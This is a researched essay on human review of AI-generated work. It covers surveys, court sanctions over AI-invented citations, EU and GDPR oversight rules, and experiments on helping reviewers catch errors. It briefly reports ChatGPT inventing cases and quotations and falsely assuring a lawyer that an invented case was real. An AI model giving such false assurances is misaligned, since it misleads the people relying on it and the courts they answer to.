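Superficial review can also shift work to someone else. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) describes a survey by BetterUp Labs and Stanford researchers in which 40% of US workers said they had received AI-generated work from colleagues in the previous month that looked good but lacked substance. Recipients estimated that each instance took almost two hours to resolve. This is a rough measure of the time lost when poor work is passed on, but it relies on people's memory and probably leaves out the rare errors that cause serious damage.

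Checking may be mentally tiring as well as time-consuming. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, use the term "brain fry" for the fatigue of using or overseeing AI beyond one's mental capacity. If checking causes this fatigue, giving a reviewer more drafts may make them check every draft less well, including the important ones.

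### What workers say they do

The best-known survey figure on unchecked AI output is that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. Lockey and Gillespie report this figure from a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Both worked on the survey, and a research partnership between the university and KPMG Australia funds Lockey's position and some of Gillespie's research.

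The 66% is the share of workers who have skipped the check at least once, so someone who skipped it once counts the same as someone who never checks anything. If every worker had an independent 5% chance of skipping the check at each use, about 66% would have skipped it at least once after 21 uses. The figure would be about the same if two-thirds of workers always skipped the check and the rest never did. The result shows that unchecked use is widespread among workers, but not how much AI output goes unchecked or how much harm follows. Some of the unchecked output may have been trivial, such as a suggested title for an internal meeting.

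Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University instead asked about specific occasions. In their study, presented at the CHI conference in 2025, 319 knowledge workers described 936 uses of generative AI at work. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they were confident in their own ability to do the task. They also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information and producing work towards verifying and adapting the AI's output.

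These are correlations between answers that the same people gave about the same events. Confidence in the AI may make people check less, but an easy task could also raise their confidence and leave less to check. The survey did not include an audit of the work for errors, so it can't show whether less effort led to more mistakes. The experiment on emissions figures, in which people who favoured AI missed more errors, provides some support for that link.

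Unlike the previous two surveys, a YouGov survey in Australia asked whether respondents' organisations share AI-generated work without checking it. The survey was conducted for Figma, which sells design software and has an interest in the message that AI work needs human judgement. Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers* reports that 27% of more than 1,000 professionals and 28% of 200 senior decision-makers said their organisation shared unchecked AI-generated work with customers and internal stakeholders. The similar percentages make it less likely that managers are unaware of the practice. But respondents may not know what their colleagues check, and the question combines customers with people inside the organisation, for whom an unchecked draft may do little harm.

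### Where records and self-reports differ

People appear to overstate how much time AI saves them, as the developers in the randomised trial did. The scoping review of patient messages found that many clinicians felt less burdened, although the measured time savings were inconsistent. Starting from a draft may take less mental effort even if it takes as long, so the clinicians' answers are better evidence about effort than about time.

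People probably also overstate how carefully they review. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of clinicians' online discussions, one clinician wrote, "I still review every note and correct mistakes". Such statements may well be true, and the unedited notes at Davis do not contradict them. But clinicians have a professional duty to review the notes they sign, so admitting to skimming is awkward. People also cannot report errors they failed to notice, so even an honest reviewer may overestimate how many they catch.

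The surveys are more likely to undercount than overcount the people who use AI output without checking it. In the Melbourne survey, 61% of employees said they had avoided revealing when they used AI, and some may have been reluctant to tell researchers too. Others may have skimmed an output and sincerely answered that they had evaluated it.

Records can also miss checks that people made. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 code reviewers to rank eight activities by how much time each took. Reviewers ranked running the code, checking its context and defensive testing higher for AI-written code than for human-written code, and ranked understanding the code's purpose and writing feedback lower. A reviewer who runs the code, finds that it works and approves it without comment has done some close review, but the company's records would show only the approval.

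This could explain part of the fall in commented reviews He and colleagues observed, but probably not all of it. The survey asked about the order of activities, not the total time, so a reviewer who had halved the time spent on every pull request could still rank testing first. Testing also cannot explain the pull requests that no person reviewed.

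## Failed sign-offs and the legal duty to check

Errors that reviewers miss seldom appear in work records. But when one causes trouble, someone may investigate who approved the output and what they checked. Courts do this in public, so many of the best-documented failures come from legal work.

### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a man suing an airline in a New York federal court filed a brief citing several cases that ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer did the research, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT said it was. Searching a legal database would have shown within minutes that the cases did not exist. The airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find them.

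Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers in 2023, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). The Court of Appeals of Georgia's opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) says the lawyers had kept defending the cases after his court questioned whether those cases existed. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he wrote that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file.

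Many more such cases have followed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put its total at 2,334 in late November 2026.

### Orders that judges signed

In two Georgia cases, neither the lawyer nor the judge caught invented citations. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders. A judge who signs such an order is reviewing someone else's draft, much like a manager who approves a chatbot's report.

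In the divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the husband gave notice by publication instead of having the papers delivered to his wife. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. Looking up either case would have shown that it did not exist.

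On appeal, the wife pointed out the two fictitious cases in the trial court's order. The husband's lawyer did not respond to the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The lawyer cited one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees. The Court of Appeals of Georgia threw out the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could impose. It made no finding about who or what had put the two cases into the order.

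Another reason the wife nearly lost was that she had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing. Without one, an appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law. The judges decided that two non-existent cases were enough to overcome this presumption. Courts thus ordinarily treat a judge's signature as a sign of proper review, and the losing side must prove otherwise.

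The other case, the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Payne v. State* (2026), concerned a woman serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. A prosecutor used AI to draft briefs opposing her request for a new trial, and then to draft the trial court's order denying it. The order contained at least nine citations to cases that do not exist or do not support the point at issue. The prosecutor later acknowledged that nobody had independently verified the AI's citations.

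The justices raised the problem at oral argument in March 2026. The prosecutor first said she did not believe the citations had been in her version of the order, which someone had since revised, but the justices pointed out that the same cases appeared in her own briefs. In May, the court suspended her from practising before it for six months and required her to complete 12 extra hours of legal education. It also cancelled the trial court's order and barred lawyers for either side from drafting the new one. The court strongly encouraged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, bearing in mind that AI may have helped to write them.

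Searching for the case names would have caught only some of these errors. When a case exists but does not support the argument, the reviewer has to read it to find the error. That takes longer, but it is ordinary legal work, and the trial judge could have done it or asked a clerk to. Each order contained a lawyer's work and carried a judge's authority, so a reader could easily have assumed that both had checked it.

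### A consultancy, two newsrooms and a peer review system

Lockey and Gillespie recount that Deloitte Australia apologised in October 2025 for AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the federal government. Press reports described references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's staff should have checked these before delivering the report, and the department that commissioned it could have checked them before publishing it. Looking up the references would have been enough to reveal the problem. Instead, Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited an academic there with a book he had never heard of. Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

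*AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), Press Gazette's running list of similar failures in journalism, reports that the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by an author who did not exist. Its editors had approved the column and could have exposed the deception by confirming the writer's identity. The outlet became suspicious only when the supposed author sent an invoice in a different name, and it then admitted the mistake. Wired had caught a fake freelancer in the same way the year before.

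Tobitt reports that the New York Times presented an AI's summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him. An editor who knew his politics might have found nothing odd in it, because it summarised them. Only a comparison with a recording or transcript, not an invoice, would have shown that he had not said those words.

Academic reviewers have also let invented sources through. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, an AI conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. The authors were responsible for their references, but reviewers could have caught most of the invented ones by searching for the titles. However, a reviewer with six papers of 50 references each would need five hours to spend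 one minute on every reference. Naito also cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another AI conference, so some reviews may have involved no person.

The estimate of one in twenty is unusual because it has a denominator, the number of accepted papers. It is the share of those papers with errors that reviewers missed. To calculate the reviewers' detection rate, someone would also need to count the submissions in which reviewers found invented references.

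### Why a list of cases gives no failure rate

Charlotin's database has no such denominator. The number of decisions in it depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, how often the AI invents something, how often the signer catches it, and how often a court notices what the signer missed and writes about it.

The total is a poor measure of review, because excellent review and no review can produce the same number. Suppose lawyers prepare a million filings with AI in a quarter, and 4% of the drafts, or 40,000, contain an invented case. If the lawyers catch 98% of these, 800 faulty filings reach the courts. If courts notice half, the database grows by 400. Now suppose lawyers prepare only 20,000 filings with AI and catch none of the 800 faulty drafts. If courts again notice half, the database also grows by 400.

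A fall in the total is just as hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin plausibly attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, but the total would also fall if people checked more closely or if judges no longer thought invented citations worth mentioning.

The most recent figures will probably also rise. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. The database has grown by about 1,620 entries since then, but the quarterly figures for 2026 total only 1,390. If both counts followed the same rules, about 230 of the new entries concern earlier cases that Charlotin had not yet found.

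The database also cannot show which groups review least carefully. Hicks notes that most of its cases involve people representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a smaller British collection, in which 64% of the 100 entries involve such people and 18% involve lawyers. Lee warns that these figures do not establish how often each group makes mistakes. The collection also includes suspected and disputed cases. People without a lawyer may check less, or they may use AI more often and have fewer ways to look up a case.

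Errors that an outsider can prove are also more likely to be publicised. Anyone with access to a legal database can show that a cited case does not exist. Hicks warns of subtler mistakes, such as arguments that quietly hurt the client, and these seldom lead to a published decision. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases of invented material, "all things considered". That may be right, but we can infer little from it about other errors that signers miss.

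The cases are better evidence of how review fails. In each, the person who approved the output either skipped an available check that would have exposed the error or did not do it properly. The cases also show that adding another approver is not enough, because the second person may rely on the first.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers have begun to require human review of AI output, so they have had to decide what counts as review. The most detailed general rule, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

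Article 14 mentions automation bias by name but sets a modest standard, requiring that the system's design enable overseers to remain aware of it. Akter and colleagues warned analysts to be sceptical of an AI's suggestions, but the warning hardly changed how often the analysts agreed with the AI. Naito cites legal scholarship arguing that the oversight requirement cannot solve automation bias in generative AI.

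A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for review or a minimum detection rate. The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This only partly resembles independent verification, because the two people can work independently of each other but may both start from the match that the machine proposed. The system's logs must identify them, but their names do not show how closely either of them looked.

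Oversight can also fail when the overseer lacks information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that read and score applications, then give a recruiter a shortlist. The recruiter makes the final decision, but someone who reads only the shortlist cannot find a good candidate whom the software wrongly left out. Punzi and colleagues add that developers who build on another company's model may lack technical information about it, which makes meaningful oversight harder for the employer using the finished system.

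Article 14 does not yet apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

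### When review removes the need for a label

Article 50(4) of the same act has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. Disclosure is not required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

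A "legal person" can be a company, so the law does not require the publisher to name an individual reviewer. The two conditions also concern the process rather than its result, so a newspaper could review an article carefully, miss one invented quotation and still have no duty to label the text.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) define published text as text that a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read, whether or not they pay. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the guidelines require the review to be substantive rather than cursory, and the exemption lapses if AI materially changes the text after sign-off. A publisher who has an editor approve an article and then asks a chatbot to shorten it may therefore need a second review or a label.

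In practice, a publisher who relies on the exemption needs a record of which version the editor approved. Under the December 2025 first draft of the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the guidelines, publishers would record who had editorial responsibility, what arrangements they had for review, when someone approved the text and which version that person approved. A publisher can use this record to prove that AI did not alter the text after approval, but not that the editor compared the text with its sources, since an editor who skimmed the article could fill in every field truthfully.

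The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the code creates no new legal duties, but that following it is an adequate way to comply. National authorities will use the guidelines as their main reference when assessing publishers. How strict the exemption is will therefore depend on what those authorities accept as proof of more than a cursory review.

### Meaningful human involvement

European data protection law has dealt with this question for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every automated decision.

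Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the computer's results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record in their risk assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

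In December 2023, the EU's highest court similarly held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. In Britain, a 2025 act made the absence of "meaningful human involvement" part of the legal definition of a solely automated decision.

This test distinguishes close from superficial review better than the AI Act's rules do, because it depends on what the reviewer contributed. It is still hard to apply to records, because a loan officer who approves a hundred recommendations in a row may have read every file or none of them. A log of the files the officer opened, or a check using deliberately planted errors, would be better evidence.

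The test also applies only to decisions with serious effects on a person, so it would not have covered Deloitte's report or the invented quotation. Proposed amendments to the GDPR may change the test, but in July 2026 they still had to go through the EU's legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

### What lawyers certify

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before AI. The Supreme Court of Georgia relied on its own rule that parties and their lawyers must ensure that filings are "carefully checked for truthfulness and accuracy". It noted that it has no rule against the responsible use of AI.

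Some courts have since added rules specifically about AI or citations. After *Payne*, a court in Cherokee County, Georgia, began requiring people to disclose any use of AI in a filing, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026). A judge can learn from a disclosure that a filing may need extra scrutiny, but not whether anyone has checked it. Naito makes the related objection that if nobody can verify disclosures on a large scale, reviewers still have to treat every submission as possibly AI-generated.

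*Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (LaGrone, 2026) reports that lawyers and people representing themselves in Florida must certify that what they cite exists and is accurate, or face sanctions. Because the certificate covers the finished document, the opposing side can test it without knowing how the author worked. A statement that someone "reviewed" the filing would be much harder to disprove.

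A lawyer who switches to a specialist tool must still check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools that retrieve real documents gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those figures are for earlier versions of the tools, but the duty would be the same with a better one.

### A responsible person or evidence of checking

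All of these rules make somebody answerable for the output, but they differ in how much that person or organisation would have to show an inspector.

| Rule | What it requires | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can oversee | The system's design and logs |
| AI Act, Article 50(4), for unlabelled text | Human review or editorial control, and someone with editorial responsibility | The review process and who is responsible |
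| GDPR, Article 22, for a decision to count as human | Meaningful human involvement | The reviewer's authority, the data considered and any decisions changed |
| Florida's court rule | Citations that exist and are accurate | The citations themselves |

None of these rules requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers find. The data protection test comes closest to requiring evidence of checking. The exemption in Article 50(4) depends most on a process that outsiders cannot see. Florida's rule largely avoids that problem because, if the citations are right, it does not matter how the lawyer checked them.

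That approach works only where an outsider can easily establish the truth. A court can look up a case, but nobody can check a doctor's note against an unrecorded conversation. For such work, a rule has to rely on either the signer's word or a record of what the signer did.

### Whether liability makes people check

One view is that the way a rule defines review hardly matters as long as the signer pays for mistakes. The economic models partly support this, since signers in them check less when other people bear the cost of missed errors. Liability brings the signer's interests closer to everyone else's and lets the signer find the cheapest way to check.

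How well a penalty deters lawyers from skipping checks depends on its size and the chance of getting caught. If a brief has 15 citations, each takes three minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking them all costs $225. If 5% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case, and the court notices half of those, a lawyer who skips the check has a 2.5% chance of getting caught. Checking then saves the lawyer money only if getting caught costs more than $9,000. The $2,500 fine in *Shahid* is well below that, though the damage to a lawyer's reputation may not be. A six-month suspension could easily cost more than $9,000.

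Courts often punish lawyers for more than failing to check. The lawyers in *Mata* had defended the invented cases after the court questioned whether they were real. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer in November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations. Severe penalties for dishonesty give lawyers a strong reason to admit an error once someone has found it, but a weaker reason to look for errors beforehand.

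It is unclear whether sanctions have made lawyers more careful. The trial court's order in *Payne* came less than three months after the decision in *Shahid*, and the prosecutor filed another faulty brief three months after that. But lawyers who heeded the warning and checked their citations would not appear in any list of cases, so the fact that one lawyer ignored it is weak evidence that sanctions don't deter.

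The opposing view is that liability can punish people without making the work safer. Naito cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system without real control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. A human reviewer can similarly protect a company by taking the blame for errors that nobody in that position could have caught.

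Naito's own argument is that reviewers can do substantive review only if they have enough time to give every output the check it needs. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, a reviewer who works 40 hours a week can check 200 outputs. If the employer sends 500, either 300 go unchecked or the checks are too short. A heavier penalty may persuade the reviewer to work faster or a little longer, but properly checking all 500 would take another 60 hours a week.

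Hiring more reviewers may bring only temporary relief. If the workload grows by 30% a year and the number of reviewers otherwise stays the same, doubling their number postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Naito presents this as a theoretical result, not a forecast, and submissions may not keep growing at that rate. Naito also cites some evidence from practice that time pressure weakens review. Patent examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion, and research found that they then searched less and granted more patents, and that the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

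The two views fit different kinds of work. Holding a lawyer liable for the citations in a signed brief is reasonable, because the lawyer can look them up and can refuse to file if there is no time. The case for liability is weaker for people representing themselves, who, as Hicks notes, often use AI because they cannot get a lawyer. It is weaker still for an employee who must approve hundreds of outputs a day and has no power to slow the queue. The employer decides how much checking that employee can do, so penalties for the employer are more likely to change it.

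Courts are still working out how to divide the blame. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a brief filed in Delaware federal court that cited invented authorities. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but fined only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

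In *Payne*, the majority admonished the district attorney's office as well as the prosecutor, because she had submitted the filings on its behalf. Two justices dissented from that part, arguing that the district attorney had to be able to trust her staff, and had already apologised, disciplined the prosecutor and promised new procedures. The majority replied that it was admonishing the office, not the district attorney personally. Admonishing the office gives it a reason to check how its staff review AI drafts, whereas penalising only the prosecutor would have left careful review mostly to the next person who signs.

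## Trials of ways to make review closer

Penalties give people a reason to check, but they don't make checking easier. Employers can also change the draft, the order of the work or the number of outputs each person reviews. Some simple measures haven't helped. In the experiment on emissions figures, a small bonus made no difference, and people who had to type their corrections accepted more wrong figures.

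Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed cases with a chatbot's recommendations. Those who saw error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, while those who saw flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. All the physicians had been trained in AI, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

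### Marking the passages to check

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes how researchers from MIT and the consultancy Accenture tested whether highlighting helps reviewers find errors. The participants, business researchers at Accenture, wrote summaries of two company profiles, starting from text by ChatGPT. They had 70 hours and could consult any source. One group saw plain text. A second saw likely errors in orange and, below the text, a list of information that ChatGPT had left out. A third saw all this, plus purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt and other sources.

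Reviewers given plain text found 17% of the omissions. Those who saw only likely errors and omissions highlighted found 54%, and those given full highlighting, which also marked text that was probably right, found 48%. The plain-text group also missed 31% more errors than the other groups in the first task and 10% more in the second. Full highlighting added 43% to the time for the first task and 61% for the second, while highlighting only likely errors and omissions made no significant difference.

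Even with a list of the omissions, people found only about half. Some may have decided that the missing information was unimportant. Their summaries were also 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's draft.

The highlighting came from a mixture of algorithms and people, so real software might do worse. The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, but the article gives no separate detection rate for them. As with AI critics, reviewers may assume that whatever the tool leaves unmarked is safe. In the worst case, reviewers would find 54% of the omissions the tool marks and none of the others. The tool would then have to mark more than about 31% of the omissions (17/54) to improve on the 17% that reviewers found in plain text.

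In a newer trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, an average accuracy rating from three other AI models, shown with a traffic-light colour. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

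The physicians in the treatment group saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The 7.6-point gain also combines flawed and sound cases, so it is unclear how much of it came from catching errors. If all three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will indicate that a wrong answer can be trusted. Shi and colleagues found that different models' errors tend to coincide, so this could happen fairly often.

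The 2026 study *More Is Not Better* found that visual cues about uncertainty made people feel better able to tell right answers from wrong ones but did not improve their decisions, according to the essay *In the AI Era, Reviewing Is Not Independent Judgment*. Organisations that test such cues should therefore measure the errors people find rather than ask whether the cues seemed helpful.

### Making a draft look less finished

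Atlassian, which sells workplace collaboration software, tested whether polished writing hides problems. Its researchers asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two planted flaws. It described a self-help website but no way of getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the website instead of the number of requests.

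One group read a rough version and another read a version that AI had polished. Readers of the polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw, 15% less likely to flag the second and 18% less willing to give feedback. These reductions are relative, so if half the readers of the rough version had flagged the first flaw, 39% of the readers of the polished version would have. Readers of the polished version also spent 62% more time on the review, so this is another case where spending more time did not mean reviewing more closely.

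A third group read the polished version with the words "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. According to Atlassian, this almost cancelled the effect. The share of readers who considered the proposal highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and readers were as willing to criticise it as they were the rough version. Adding the label takes almost no effort, but because this group saw both the label and the request, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

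People under 30 and entry-level staff found far fewer flaws in the polished version, while polish made little difference to managers or to people aged 46 and over. An AI model judged whether each person had spotted the flaws based on their written answers, so the results depend partly on the model's accuracy.

An "Early Draft" label suits drafts that colleagues exchange while there is still time to change the plan. It would be false on the report that goes to a client, and readers may stop noticing it if it appears on everything. Reviewers could spot both planted flaws by thinking about the proposal, so the experiment provides no evidence that a label would make them open a filing and check a figure.

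### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who write down their own answer first have something to compare with the AI's. Designers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before they can continue. Another example is a delay before the AI's suggestion appears. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), such steps reduced people's reliance on wrong AI recommendations more than explanations did. But people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. The steps helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a similar pattern in a later experiment with 1,000 students using ChatGPT.

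Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't remove its influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. A regression on 560 observations gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. With those weights, an expert who first said 40% and then saw 60% would finish at about 48%. The experts moved towards the AI's figure whether this made their answer better or worse, although averaging two estimates is often sensible.

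An organisation can avoid this problem by saving the reviewer's own answer before showing them the AI's. If the two differ by more than an agreed amount, a second reviewer who has seen neither can decide. The saved answer is then an independent check, whatever the first reviewer does after seeing the AI's figure. However, someone has to do the task from scratch, which uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

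Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared clinicians who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own with clinicians who answered first. Seventy clinicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, 27 in the AI-first group and 43 in the answer-first group. The AI then wrote a comparison of the two analyses, and the clinicians gave a final answer. The AI-first group scored 85% and the answer-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI-first group took an average of 631 seconds per case and the answer-first group 688, which was not a significant difference.

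This result is weak evidence against answering first as a way to catch errors. The AI alone averaged 87%, while clinicians without it averaged 75%, so anything that made clinicians agree with the AI more would tend to raise their scores. Among clinicians who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved the score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. A trial with planted errors would show which order protects people better when the AI is wrong.

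The clinicians also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when the clinician did. An AI that has seen the reviewer's answer may repeat it, and then its agreement is poor evidence that the answer is right. The software should therefore keep the AI and the reviewer from seeing each other's answers until both are complete.

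Other forced pauses make reviewers answer questions about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two kinds on 214 people, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the AI's plan. A second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

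People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered changes accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people who did no exercise. Doing both exercises didn't help either. The group that looked for assumptions was the most accurate in the raw comparison but the least accurate after adjustment for the tasks and differences between participants. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions exercise, but their data don't show that it is better than no exercise.

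Participants considered the other exercise more helpful, even though the people who did it accepted faulty drafts most often. An employer who relied on staff opinion to choose between the two would probably have picked the less effective one.

### Why explanations can increase acceptance

An AI's explanation does not always help a reviewer judge its answer. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* notes that, in earlier research, people accepted wrong answers just as readily when the AI explained them. According to the essay on independent judgement, explanations sometimes even increased acceptance, because they usually support the AI's answer and so give the reader more reasons to agree without offering a separate starting point.

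A convincing explanation may be only weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and writes a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 720 are right with a convincing explanation and 160 are wrong with one. A reader who finds an explanation convincing should therefore be 720/880, or about 82%, confident in the answer, barely more than the 80% before reading it. A reader who treats the explanation as strong evidence will accept more answers, including wrong ones.

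Explanations help when they make the answer easier to check. *Explanations can reduce overreliance* argues that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, and it reports situations in which explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers. In terms of Lijo's search model, a useful explanation shortens the time needed to find an error, as links to the filings would. A paragraph on why a figure is plausible would only add reading.

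### Planting errors to test reviewers

A manager can plant errors in the work and measure how many of them reviewers find. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, since they know the next draft could contain one.

Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in a week's drafts and the reviewer finds 12. The estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the reviewer had found 60 of 100, the interval would be about 50% to 70%. A manager who tests each person with 20 errors can therefore identify someone who finds almost nothing, but can't reliably rank two reviewers with fairly similar detection rates.

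The same test can be used to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the reviewer also finds 30 real errors in those drafts. If real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, 30 is about 60% of the total, so the drafts had about 50 real errors and about 20 remain. With the detection rates at the ends of the first interval, the number remaining could be from about 7 to 53.

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes software for US airports that would insert these into X-ray images and record each screener's responses. Britain requires the method, called threat image projection, for cabin baggage, and the contractor QinetiQ has supported its use there for over 20 years. The software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports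 a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many tests a screener's score needs before it is reliable. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from chance. If a test has a reliability of *r*, making it *m* times as long changes this to

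*mr*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

In the first six months, 93 fake images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough first indication. By the formula, doubling the number of images would raise the reliability to about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images per screener, averaged over the four years. As scores rose towards 100%, screeners became harder to tell apart, and in the last six months even a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images. Planted errors that nearly everyone finds are therefore of little use for comparing reviewers.

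These numbers would be hard to reach in an office. The airport's system put fake threats into about 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a reviewer would have to check about 3,450 drafts to encounter 100 planted errors. At 12 minutes a draft and 40 hours a week, this would take 17 weeks. A manager could plant errors more often, but each one takes some of the reviewer's time, and a reviewer who gets used to frequent errors may be less alert without them. Measuring a whole team is easier, because the manager can combine everyone's results.

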